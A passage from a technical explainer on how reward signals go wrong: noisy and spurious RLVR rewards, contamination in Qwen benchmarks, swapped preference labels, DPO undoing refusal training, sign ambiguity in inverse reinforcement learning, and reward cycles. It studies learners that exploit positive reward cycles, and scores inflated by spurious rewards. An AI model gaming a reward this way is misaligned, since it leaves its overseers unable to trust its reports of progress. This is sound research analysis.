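These gains are probably smaller than they look. The model started at about 5% in this set-up, but Shao and colleagues measured 41.6% for the same model before training, with a different prompt. Much of the climb to 72% may therefore have come from learning to present answers in the expected form. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to such baselines in general, and argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what a better prompt alone achieves.

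Meta's Llama-3.1-8B did much worse under Lv and colleagues' flips. With feedback flipped on 30% of questions, its MATH-500 score fell to 0, even though J was still 0.4, which predicts slower learning rather than collapse. Lv and colleagues attributed this to Llama's weaker reasoning but did not isolate the cause. The equation may have failed here because it describes the average update, while a real run takes a limited number of noisy steps. If a model seldom finds right answers, random updates may ruin basic behaviors, such as finishing an answer in the required format, before the useful signal builds up.

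The harm also depends on whether the flips affect single answers or the whole group of answers to a question. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment with unit tests in which flipping 10% of individual answers lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15% of whole groups lowered it by no more than 2. This contradicts Lv and colleagues' expectation that flips to single answers would do little lasting harm. Rad and colleagues' equation suggests a possible reason, since reversing every reward in a group leaves $\sigma$ unchanged, whereas flipping single answers usually increases it, which weakens the signal further. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the loss from random flips ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points. J is a good guide to the direction of learning, but not to how much noise a given model can tolerate.

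### When the wrong reward raises the score

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialized for mathematics, was one of the models that improved under Shao and colleagues' misleading rewards. It scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training. The researchers tried several rewards.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
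| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

To choose wrong labels, they sampled 64 answers to each question, took the most common one, and kept only the questions where it was wrong. Correct answers therefore never received a reward. J was negative, yet the model's test score rose almost as much as it did with correct labels.

This reward only partly reversed the correct one, because a wrong answer also got no reward unless it matched the label. Shao and colleagues suspect that many labels were close to the truth, so reaching them still took mostly sound reasoning. Labels meant to be wrong can also be right by accident. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 16.4% of the labels built from a model's mistakes turned out to be correct. *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026), from the AI laboratory of the investment firm Bridgewater, disputes the broader idea that this kind of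 training tolerates large amounts of wrong data.

Llama and OLMo models gained little from the coin toss or the wrong labels, and some got worse. Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why Qwen was different.

GRPO clips its updates, typically keeping a token's probability within 20% of its old value. When rewards are assigned by coin toss, the pushes up and down should cancel out. But a token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach, while a token at 0.5 has to stop at 0.6. Clipping could therefore favour whatever the model already tends to do. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, though it couldn't run the code, and those answers were right more often than the rest. Under random rewards, the share rose to more than 95%. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the consistent gain disappeared, and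 a later abstract of theirs presents clipping as the explanation.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their repeated runs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved with clipping off and sometimes declined with it on. Clipping was active at most 0.2% of the time, and they calculated that it contributed at least 17 times less than the unclipped signal. Shao and colleagues had found that runs without clipping could improve or decline by chance, so the two groups may have seen different samples of a very noisy process.

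**Contamination.** Qwen may have seen the test questions before. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, it reproduced none. On this account, random rewards help the model recall answers it has already memorized. Shao and colleagues' results fit this reasonably well. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, training with the coin toss and training with the wrong labels each raised the score by 10.2 points. On the 2025 AIME, which was held after the models' training data was collected, the rewards other than correct answers changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

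Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and gave partial credit for answers close to the right value. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards made its training unstable and brought no reliable gain. When they inverted the reward, so that the best answers earned the least, performance collapsed quickly. Long sums are a narrow test of mathematical reasoning, but on this test the model's performance did depend on whether the reward favored better or worse answers.

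Chen and colleagues argued that a model benefits from random rewards if it is already good at the task. A version of Llama trained on a stronger model's reasoning improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of random rewards, although its training later became unstable and its score dropped. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less, despite possible contamination. But they say that the Llama version's base and teacher models both show contamination on MATH-500, which makes it a poor counterexample to the contamination explanation. *Mirage or Method? (2025)* also favours the ability explanation, and finds that a model tolerates noisy rewards when its existing skills suit the task.

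Chen and colleagues' mathematics explains why strong models remain stable under random rewards better than it explains why they improve. They show that when $n$ of $G$ answers are right, random rewards reduce the signal favouring right answers by an average of $n(G-n)/G$. For 16 answers, the loss is 4 when half are right and 1.75 when 14 are right, so a strong model loses less. But this loss is the entire signal that correct rewards would have provided, so on average even a strong model learns nothing from random rewards about which answers are right.

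Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, examined the internals of Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training it on spurious rewards. On MATH-500, the model had become more confident of the correct final answers but worse at predicting the text as a whole. They traced the recall of memorized answers largely to layers 18 to 20, and by scaling particular neurons they could strengthen or suppress the gains on contaminated tests. On LiveMathBench, the model improved slightly, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues think it was learning to set out its solutions better.

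Memorization, with some contribution from formatting, is now the best-supported explanation for Qwen2.5-Math-7B's improvement on MATH-500. The reason other models sometimes improve is less clear, and clipping may still contribute.

A rising score does not prove that the reward points the right way. A developer who had used the wrong labels by mistake would have seen Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rise from 49.4% to 73.5%, only five points less than with correct labels. A second run with random rewards would have shown that most of the gain did not depend on the labels.

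### Swapped preference labels

Many tasks have no verifier and rely on a reward model instead. The usual way to train one, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, assumes that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability $S(r(a)-r(b))$. Here $r$ is the score and $S(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Training chooses $r$ to minimize

$$L(r) = -\sum \log S\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

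Suppose a script swaps the "preferred" and "rejected" columns. The difference inside $S$ becomes $r(\text{rejected}) - r(\text{preferred})$, which is what $-r$ would have produced on the correct data. Each scoring function therefore has the same loss on the swapped data as its negative has on the correct data. If $r^*$ fits the correct data best, $-r^*$ fits the swapped data best, and equally well. (The network has to be able to represent both. It can if its last step is a weighted sum, since negating the weights negates the score.)

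Ordinary accuracy checks will miss swapped preference labels if the same script prepared the test data. If a reward model agrees with 75% of the correct test pairs, flipping the sign of its scores gives a model that agrees with 75% of the swapped ones. Reinforcement learning will then maximize $-r^*$ while the KL penalty keeps its proper sign, the same combination that led GPT-2 to produce fluent but offensive text.

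If the script swaps only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pairs at random, the factor from the verifier analysis returns. Suppose people prefer $a$ with probability $P$. The labels then favour $a$ with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

When 40% of the labels are wrong, an 88% preference appears in the data as a 57.6% preference. The reward model can still learn which answer people prefer, but it needs more data to do so reliably. If more than 50% of the labels are wrong, it learns the opposite preference.

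A reward model also makes errors of its own. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with reward models that were 85%, 75% and 65% accurate, and had GPT-4o compare the resulting answers. Training with the 85% reward model gave a net advantage of only 4 percentage points over the 75% one, but 25 points over the 65% one. Accuracy may not fully explain the difference, because the weakest reward model also gave scores bunched closely together.

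### Correct labels that favour the opposite answer

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. For a preferred answer $w$ and a rejected answer $l$, it minimizes

$$-\log S\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(w)}{\rho(w)} - \log\frac{\pi(l)}{\rho(l)}\right]\right)$$

As before, $\pi$ gives probabilities under the model in training, $\rho$ gives them under the original model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the original. Swapping the labels reverses the direction of DPO training, just as it reverses a reward model. DPO can also train the model in the wrong direction even when every label is correct.

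The loss depends only on the gap between the two terms in brackets, so training can reduce it while making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. The lost probability must go to other answers, including ones that nobody compared. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability. They found that training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes".

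To see how this can happen, suppose a model describes each word by two numbers, one for how strongly it denies something and one for how plain it is. The model scores a word by multiplying each number by its current weight, then turns the scores into probabilities. The weights start at 1 for denial and 0 for plainness.

| Word | Denial | Plainness | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
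| No | 2 | 1 | 49.5% | 26.8% |
| Never | 2 | 0 | 49.5% | 0.2% |
| Yes | −2 | 2 | 0.9% | 73.0% |

"No" and "Never" deny equally strongly, so labeling "No" as the better answer shows only that the plainer word is better. If training adjusts the two weights, it leaves the weight on denial at 1 and raises the weight on plainness, here to 5. "No" then scores far above "Never", which matches the label, but "Yes" is plainer still and now scores higher than both.

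Razin and colleagues showed that the same thing can undo safety training. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse harmful requests more reliably, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The model already refused most of these requests, so many of the training pairs compared one refusal with another. They traced the problem to pairs whose two answers had similar internal representations, and filtering out such pairs reduced it.

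A related problem can occur even with a perfect verifier. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found that GRPO sometimes barely raises the probability of right answers, or even lowers it. A wrong answer may share many correct steps with a right one, and GRPO penalizes all of its tokens equally, including those in the correct steps. To counter this, they reduced the penalty on the tokens in wrong answers that contribute most to the effect.

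## Why behaviour alone does not reveal which way an agent is optimizing

The call-centre tool picks the same rota whether it minimizes the share of callers who hang up or maximizes the negative of that share. This is convenient for programmers, but it is a problem for anyone trying to infer an agent's objective from its behaviour, because the agent's choices look the same either way.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's objective (its reward) from its behaviour (its policy). A robot might watch a person drive, infer what they care about, and serve those aims better than the driver does.

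Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give three reasons why a policy does not determine the reward. If everything earns the same reward, every policy is optimal, including the observed one. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change which policies are optimal. And two different rewards may favour the same actions in the situations observed, as when a driver keeps to the speed limit either from caution or from fear of a fine. Watching the driver on an empty private road might distinguish these two motives, but a reward with its sign reversed is harder to rule out.

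### A planner and a reward

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer about someone whose rationality is unknown. They explain behaviour using a reward $R$, which is what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which is the procedure, biases included, that turns a reward into a policy. A pair $(p, R)$ explains the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

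Every planner has a reversed version, $-p$, which treats each reward as $p$ would treat its negative:

$$(-p)(R) = p(-R)$$

If the reversed planner receives the reversed reward, the two minus signs cancel:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

If $p$ always picks the best option, $-p$ always picks the worst, so a perfect maximizer of $R$ acts exactly like a perfect minimizer of $-R$.

Suppose a manager chooses a rota that loses 5% of callers over one that loses 20%. Perhaps the manager wants callers to get through and chooses well, or wants them to give up but reliably picks the option that serves this aim worst. Offering more rotas won't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same choice each time. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, and the ambiguity remains. Asking the manager doesn't resolve it either, because an answer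 is also behaviour, and a planner that defeats its own aims could give a misleading one.

Adding two cancelling minus signs to a physical law leaves its predictions unchanged, so physicists can ignore the altered version. Someone who only wants to predict the manager can ignore the reversed pair for the same reason. But the sign matters to someone who wants to help the manager. A tool that infers $R$ and plans better than the manager might find a rota that loses only 2% of callers, while a tool that infers $-R$ might find one that loses 60%.

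If the tool gives $R$ a probability of $q$ and $-R$ the rest, the expected reward of any option is

$$qR + (1-q)(-R) = (2q-1)R$$

At $q = 0.5$ every option is worth zero, so the tool has no basis for ranking one rota above another. At $q = 0.6$ it ranks the rotas exactly as $R$ does, although there is still a 40% chance that this ranking is the opposite of what the manager wants. The tool ranks the rotas correctly if it assigns the correct sign any probability above 0.5, but behaviour alone cannot show which sign should get the higher probability.

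### Why simplicity does not settle it

Choosing the simpler explanation does little to help an observer decide between $(p, R)$ and $(-p, -R)$, because the two pairs have nearly the same complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Adding a short instruction to negate both parts turns a program for $(p, R)$ into one for $(-p, -R)$, and that instruction is the same length however complicated the person is.

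The two pairs of decision rule and scoring table may differ in length, and a strict preference for simplicity would pick the shorter pair. If each extra bit halves the probability of an explanation, three extra bits make the reversed pair eight times less likely. But a difference that small depends on the programming language. "Choose the smallest" takes about as long to write as "choose the largest", and a table that scores answered calls at −1 is about as long as one that scores them at +1. Further observation can't increase the shorter pair's advantage, since both pairs fit every observation equally well.

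Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that preferring simpler explanations would favour some absurd ones over the true one. An observer could say that the manager wants nothing and follows a fixed policy, or that the manager wants only to do whatever the manager in fact does. They conjecture that a sensible account of a person's aims and biases is more complex than either of these. This conjecture is less secure than the argument about signs, because a sensible account could be long and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. The argument about signs doesn't depend on the conjecture.

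### How much an observer has to assume

Few people would take the reversed manager seriously, because we assume that people tend to choose what they prefer. Most methods for learning rewards build this assumption into their formulas. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions, and think humans must share many of them, since we often agree about what other people want.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that one such formula covers many kinds of feedback, from comparing two outputs to switching off a robot. For two options it is the Bradley–Terry formula used to train reward models, with a coefficient $\beta$ added:

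$$P(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,[r(a)-r(b)]}}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option, and has nothing to do with the KL penalty. At zero the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows they almost always choose the option with the higher reward. If the manager picks the 5% rota on nine days out of ten, many explanations fit:

| Explanation | $\beta$ | Reward of the 5% rota minus reward of the 20% rota |
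|---|---|---|
| Cares a lot, chooses fairly reliably | 1 | 2.2 |
| Cares less, chooses more reliably | 2 | 1.1 |
| Prefers losing callers, usually picks the worse option | −1 | −2.2 |

The data determine only the product of the last two columns. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the ambiguity between explanations like the top two, where a careful player with little at stake looks just like a careless player with a lot at stake. The bottom row extends this ambiguity to negative numbers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) excludes that row by defining $\beta$ as zero or positive. The sign matters because, in Jeon and colleagues' scheme, a robot whose user switches it off should infer that it was about to do something bad, but with a negative $\beta$ it would infer that it had been doing well.

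An observer can estimate $\beta$ without assuming it is positive by using choices whose rewards are already known. The survey calls these known rewards a calibration reward function and notes that $\beta$ can't be identified without one. Suppose we know that paying a certain fine is one unit of reward worse for the manager than avoiding it. If the manager avoids the fine nine times in ten, $\beta$ is 2.2, and the 5% rota must be better than the 20% rota by one unit. If the manager pays the fine nine times in ten, $\beta$ is −2.2, and the manager prefers to lose callers. Because the known reward difference fixes both the sign and the scale of $\beta$, an observer can learn as much from a person who is reliably wrong as from one who is reliably right.

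This works only if the manager is as reliable about rotas as about fines. A manager might choose rotas sensibly but consistently choose the worse phone menu because they read a chart upside down. An observer who assumed a positive $\beta$ for every decision would conclude that the manager likes confusing menus. The assumption that people are not anti-rational is therefore a small one about behaviour in general, but a much larger one if it has to hold for every type of decision.

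Milder mistakes about $\beta$ can also cause problems. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that overestimating $\beta$ is particularly harmful, since the learner then treats errors as strong evidence of what people want. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a separate $\beta$ for each comparison, based on how reliable the judgment is likely to be. A lower but still positive $\beta$ makes the learner discount a doubtful choice. To infer the opposite preference, the learner would need a negative $\beta$ and an independent reason to think the person had chosen the worse option.

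Later work on identifiability has mostly fixed the planner and asked what remains uncertain about the reward. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), even unlimited data leave room for changes of the form

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$$

where $s'$ is the next situation, $\gamma$ is the discount per step and $\Phi$ is any function of the situation. The change, known as potential shaping, pays a bonus in one situation and takes it back in the next, so the bonuses cancel over time and behaviour stays the same. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that these are the only undetectable changes in a fixed environment, apart from changes in situations that never arise, and that they never give one action an advantage over another.

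Reversing the reward from $R$ to $-R$ changes it by $2R$, which would leave the agent's behaviour unchanged only if the agent had no preference among its actions. An observer can therefore infer the sign of the reward from behaviour, but only by knowing that the agent maximizes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives exact conditions for how far real behaviour can depart from the standard planners before the inferred reward becomes misleading.

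Learning the planner from data can weaken the assumption but doesn't remove it. Armstrong and Mindermann regard one such attempt as promising. It started with a noisily rational planner, which supplied the sign of the objective, and then used data to adapt that planner to an agent with systematic biases.

### Which way an action pushes

Even someone who always acts rationally may be mistaken about what an action will do. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who has a full house and must call or fold against Bob. Only one of the 990 hands Bob could hold would beat hers, but he has been betting as if he had it. Alice calls. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, because of his confidence, that she will lose. In this hand the two rewards are opposites, and Alice is rational under both.

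If $P$ is Alice's estimate of her chance of winning, she calls when $(2P-1)$ times the value she places on winning is positive. Her call reveals the sign of the product, but not the sign of either factor. An observer who assumes she is rational could learn more by watching her play when she can see Bob's cards. Reading her mental algorithm would also help, if the observer knew which part stood for Bob's hand.

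Alice's two factors correspond to two directions that an optimizer can get wrong. Objective direction is whether more of something is better or worse. Action direction is whether a given action produces more or less of it. Someone in an unfamiliar shower who wants warmer water may not know which way to turn the tap, but they can find out by turning it a little and feeling the result. Someone asked to set the shower for a stranger can't learn from turning the tap whether the stranger likes it hot or cold.

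Control engineers have a general solution to the tap problem. Take a system with a single variable $y$, such as a boat's distance from its course, which should go to zero:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = ay + bu$$

The engineer chooses the control $u$ without knowing $a$, which sets how the boat drifts by itself, or $b$, which sets how strongly and in which direction the control pushes. If $b$ is positive, the engineer can use $u = -ky$ and let $k$ rise until the correction overcomes the drift. If $b$ is negative, the same rule pushes the boat away from its course, and the push gets stronger as $k$ rises.

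In 1983 Stephen Morse conjectured that no smooth controller could handle both signs. Nussbaum disproved this the same year in *Some remarks on a conjecture in parameter adaptive control* (1983). Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2023), in *Funnel control*, explain the idea with the rule

$$u = N(k)\,y, \qquad \frac{dk}{dt} = y^2, \qquad N(k) = k^2\cos k$$

While $y$ differs from zero, $k$ keeps rising. The cosine makes the controller push first one way and then the other, and the factor $k^2$ makes each swing stronger than the last. Once the controller pushes the right way hard enough, $y$ shrinks, $k$ stops rising, and the controller's sign stops changing.

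To see why it must succeed, note that $y^2$ changes at the rate $2(a+bN(k))\,y^2$. Since $y^2$ is also the rate at which $k$ rises, integrating gives

$$y^2 = y_0^2 + 2a(k-k_0) + 2b\int_{k_0}^{k} N(\kappa)\,d\kappa$$

If $k$ grew without bound, the average value of $N$ would swing to arbitrarily large positive and negative values. Whichever sign $b$ has, one of those swings would eventually make the right-hand side negative, which is impossible because $y^2$ can't be negative. So $k$ must level off, and $y$ must go to zero.

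With $a = 1$, $y$ starting at 1 and $k$ at 0, the formula gives these results:

| | $b = 1$ | $b = -1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Largest value of $y$ | 2.3 | 7.1 |
| Final value of $k$ | 2.8 | 6.1 |
| Final value of $N(k)$ | −7.4 | 37 |

When $b$ is 1, the controller first pushes the wrong way but soon corrects itself. When $b$ is −1, it first pushes the right way but too weakly, then pushes the wrong way, and then pushes the right way again with enough force.

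Probing can be dangerous. Fu and Barmish (1986), in *Adaptive Stabilization of Linear Systems Via Switching Control*, simulated a related controller that let the variable grow from 1 to 300,000 before bringing it back. They also showed that a small, persistent measurement error can make a Nussbaum-type controller unstable, because the error keeps adding to $k$ when the true value is near zero and the controller eventually changes sign again. Their own design avoids wild searches by switching among a finite list of controllers, but it requires the engineer to know more about the system in advance.

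The Nussbaum gain works because the engineer has already decided that $y$ should be zero. The $y^2$ term keeps the search going whenever $y$ is not zero. If nobody had decided whether the boat should stay on course or leave it, the same experiment would reveal which way the rudder pushed but not where the boat should go.

### The loss of Vega flight VV17

In November 2020 a European Vega rocket failed while carrying two satellites, the Spanish SEOSAT-Ingenio and the French TARANIS. Its first three stages worked normally. When the fourth stage ignited, eight minutes after liftoff, the rocket left its planned path and then went out of control.

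An independent commission traced the loss of Vega flight VV17 to the lines to the actuators that steer the fourth stage's thrust. Workers had routed and connected these lines wrongly, "inverting steering commands", according to ESA's *Loss of Vega flight VV17* (2020). The assembly procedure was misleading, and later checks did not catch the mistake because they did not fully match the requirements. The commission found no flaw in the qualification of the design.

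SpaceNews reported that two cables were inverted. ESA's announcement leaves open whether this reversed each command or sent the commands for one actuator to the other, but a swap can also make a correction push the wrong way. In a simple model, let $x$ and $y$ be the errors along two axes, and suppose each correction should shrink its own error at a rate $k$. After a swap,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -ky, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -kx$$

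The controller still shrinks the sum of the errors, $x+y$, but it amplifies their difference, $x-y$, which grows at the rate $k(x-y)$.

The rocket had been given the right destination, but its steering commands had the wrong effect, so this was an error of action direction. Someone who saw only the flight path could also have concluded that the wiring was correct and the guidance program was designed to steer the rocket off course. The investigators could rule this out because they knew where the rocket was meant to go and could inspect how it had been built.

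A call-centre tool could discover by experiment that closing the evening shift raises the share of callers who hang up before being answered from 12% to 20%. To learn whether that is an improvement, it needs to be given at least one comparison between outcomes, such as that a day when every caller gets through is better than a day when none does. It also needs a reason to think that, between those extremes, days are better when more callers get through. People often try to supply this information through rewards and punishments, but these help only if the learner interprets them as intended.

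## Mistaking what a reward number stands for

Suppose an owner wants a dog to walk three steps up a path and into the house, and gives it +1 for every step toward the house and −0.5 for every step back. A dog that goes straight in earns 3. A dog that walks back and forth for 20 steps gains 10 for the forward steps and loses 5 for the backward ones, so it earns 5, and it can earn more by continuing.

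The owner has praised the right steps and scolded the wrong ones. The dog goes wrong because it adds up numbers that the owner meant as comments on single steps. A reward number can stand for at least three kinds of thing:

| Reading | What +1 for a step means | What the learner should do |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Here is one unit of something worth having. | Collect as much as possible over time. |
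| Message | That was the right step. | Work out which behaviour the teacher wants, and do it. |
| Forecast or comparison | That step leads to good results, or to better ones than usual. | Take the action that scores highest now. |

The value of a situation, $V(s)$, is the total reward a learner can expect from that point on. $Q(s,a)$ is the total it can expect if it takes action $a$ first. The difference, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, is called the action's advantage and measures how much better or worse the action is than the learner's usual behaviour in that situation.

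A loop that brings the learner back to where it started with a net profit is a positive reward cycle. Whether the dog exploits one depends on how far ahead it looks. If a dog one step from the door discounts rewards by a factor of $\gamma$ per step, going in is worth 1 to it, while stepping back and shuttling forever is worth

$$\frac{\gamma - 0.5}{1-\gamma^2}$$

This value is more than 1 if $\gamma$ is above about 0.82, so only a fairly short-sighted dog goes in. The owner could also break the cycle by subtracting a full point for each backward step, or by giving a treat only at the door.

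### How people use rewards and punishments

If people meant their rewards as quantities, they would avoid creating such cycles. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested whether they do. They compared two model learners. The reward maximizer treats feedback $f$ as a quantity and picks the action with the highest

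$$Q(s_t,a_t) = f_t + \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma f_{t+1} + \gamma^2 f_{t+2} + \dots\right]$$

The action-signalling learner treats feedback as evidence about the policy $\pi^*$ that the teacher has in mind. After a history $h$ of situations, actions and feedback, it believes

$$P(\pi^* \mid h) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

and picks the action that is most likely to be the one the teacher wants. In the version that people later trained, feedback of $f$ multiplies the odds that a step was correct by $e^{2f}$. A biscuit (+1) makes them 7.4 times higher, a shock (−1) makes them 7.4 times lower, and no reaction leaves them alone. A second biscuit for the same step makes this learner more certain, but gives it no reason to repeat the step for the sake of a third.

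The task took place on a grid of nine tiles. A virtual dog started at the bottom left and had to reach a house at the top right by going up twice and right twice, without entering the four garden tiles at the bottom right. Teachers responded to each move on a scale from a shock to a few treats, with scolding, no response and praise in between.

| Experiment | Teachers | What they taught | Result |
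|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 39 | 24 different dogs, one move each | 36 teachers (92%) produced a positive reward cycle |
| 1b, physical feedback | 40 | The same, with taps and rubs in place of scolding and praise | 36 (90%) |
| 1b, verbal feedback | 40 | The same, with only scolding and praise | 35 (88%) |
| 2a | 37 | One dog that improved whatever they did | A six-step loop on the last day earned +0.67 on average |
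| 2b | 41 | The same, with seven perfect days before the loop | The loop earned +0.19, statistically indistinguishable from zero |
| 3a, 3b, 3c | 180 each | Algorithms that learned from the feedback | Teachers could teach action-signalling learners the whole task, but not reward maximizers |

In the first two experiments, Ho and colleagues also asked teachers which mixtures of punishment and reward a dog would find worthwhile. They counted a loop through the garden as a cycle only if the teacher's answers implied that the dog would find it worthwhile. The teachers had therefore created incentives that, by their own account, would tempt a dog to repeat the loop.

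Some results don't fit the idea that feedback means "right" or "wrong". Of the 39 teachers in experiment 1a, 15 followed that pattern, but 16 rewarded any step onto a path tile, even one that led away from the house. A learner that took each treat to mean "that was the right move" would misunderstand those 16 teachers too. In experiment 2b, teachers rewarded correct steps less and less as the dog kept getting them right, which suggests that people partly use rewards to comment on progress.

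The third set of experiments gave teachers a chance to notice that something was wrong. Each experiment had 180 participants, divided among four reward-maximizing algorithms and two action-signalling ones. All six algorithms learned to stay on the path, but the reward maximizers tended to walk up and down it collecting praise. Teachers still didn't reduce their rewards for the early steps. In experiment 3a, they gave slightly larger rewards to the algorithms that planned ahead, which were harder to teach than those that learned by habit. The results were similar when the learner was presented as a four-year-old boy walking to the bathroom.

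In simulations, all six algorithms could learn from a teacher who rewarded the dog for entering the house and punished it for walking backwards or into the garden, so the task itself was not too hard. This feedback works under both readings, but people rarely think to give it.

Ho and colleagues' participants knew that the dogs were virtual, and feedback was the algorithms' only objective. A real dog might get tired of walking up and down, or want to go indoors. The experiments also didn't test how dogs and children interpret praise. The results are strong evidence about what teachers mean by a reward, but only indirect evidence about how often living learners misunderstand it.

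### The same step, praised and then scolded

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) found that people may reward or punish the same action depending on how well the learner did before. Participants trained a virtual dog that had previously been bad, alright or good at reaching a goal. In the final round, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoided the forbidden tiles but wasn't the shortest. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants gave the first step an average of +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

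No fixed reward for that step could produce these numbers, but advantage can. Suppose three routes are worth 1, 2 and 3. While the dog takes the worst route, the middle one has an advantage of 2 − 1 = +1. Once it takes the best route, the middle one has an advantage of 2 − 3 = −1. The best route's own advantage falls to zero as the dog adopts it, which would explain why trainers praise less as a dog improves. (It doesn't explain why the "alright" dogs got a lower average than the good ones.)

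MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH, treats the trainer's feedback as advantage. It uses that feedback in place of the advantage estimate in the ordinary policy-gradient rule, so praise makes the action more likely and silence changes nothing. An older method, TAMER, learns to predict the trainer's feedback and takes the action with the highest prediction. If the trainer stops praising a step because the agent has mastered it, TAMER may learn to treat the step as worthless and stop taking it. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a 2019 survey, notes that the two methods pursue different objectives because they interpret feedback differently.

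A learner might not have to choose one interpretation of its feedback. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) proved in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that a variant of COACH converges whether the trainer gives rewards, advantages, or marks of 1 for a correct action and 0 for an incorrect one. The variant credits each action with all the feedback that follows it, discounted by $\gamma$ per step. If the feedback is advantages, the later ones average zero under the learner's current policy, so including them does no harm. If it is marks of 1 and 0, a learner that always acts correctly gets the highest total.

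But the proof for marks assumes that the learner can keep earning them forever. If the episode ends at the door, a far-sighted dog does better by shuttling, which is the survival bias described earlier. The trainer can fix this by continuing to award a mark for every moment the dog stays in the house.

### When a reward model learns advantage

Developers often train reward models on comparisons between short clips of behaviour. The usual formula assumes that people prefer the clip with the larger partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, asked what happens if people really judge clips by regret, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When chance plays no part, the regret of a clip is

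$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \left[\sum r + V^*(\text{end})\right]$$

where $V^*$ is the value of a situation to someone who acts optimally from then on.

Suppose the dog loses one point for every step it takes until it reaches the house. One clip shows it taking two steps toward the house, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so a person judging by partial return would have no preference. The first clip has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, for two wasted steps and two more to undo them. Under the logistic formula used for reward models, a person judging by regret would choose the first clip about 98% of the time, and most people would surely choose it too. Knox and colleagues had earlier found that regret predicts human preferences better than partial return does.

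If the judges compare clips by regret, training finds a function whose sum over each clip matches the clip's negative regret. This function is the optimal advantage, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$. The developers mistake it for a reward and train an agent to maximize its sum.

Using the advantage function as a reward is harmless if the function is exact. The best action in any situation has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative one, so an agent maximizes its total by always taking the best action. For the dog, a forward step scores 0 and a backward step scores −2, so walking in totals 0 and shuttling back and forth for 20 steps totals −20. Learning is also faster, because the immediate score already takes long-term consequences into account.

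Multiplying those two scores by 0.75 and adding 1 gives +1 and −0.5, the numbers the owner started with. The multiplication doesn't change which behaviour is best, so the added 1 alone causes the shuttling, much as added points made the mug-carrying robot delay.

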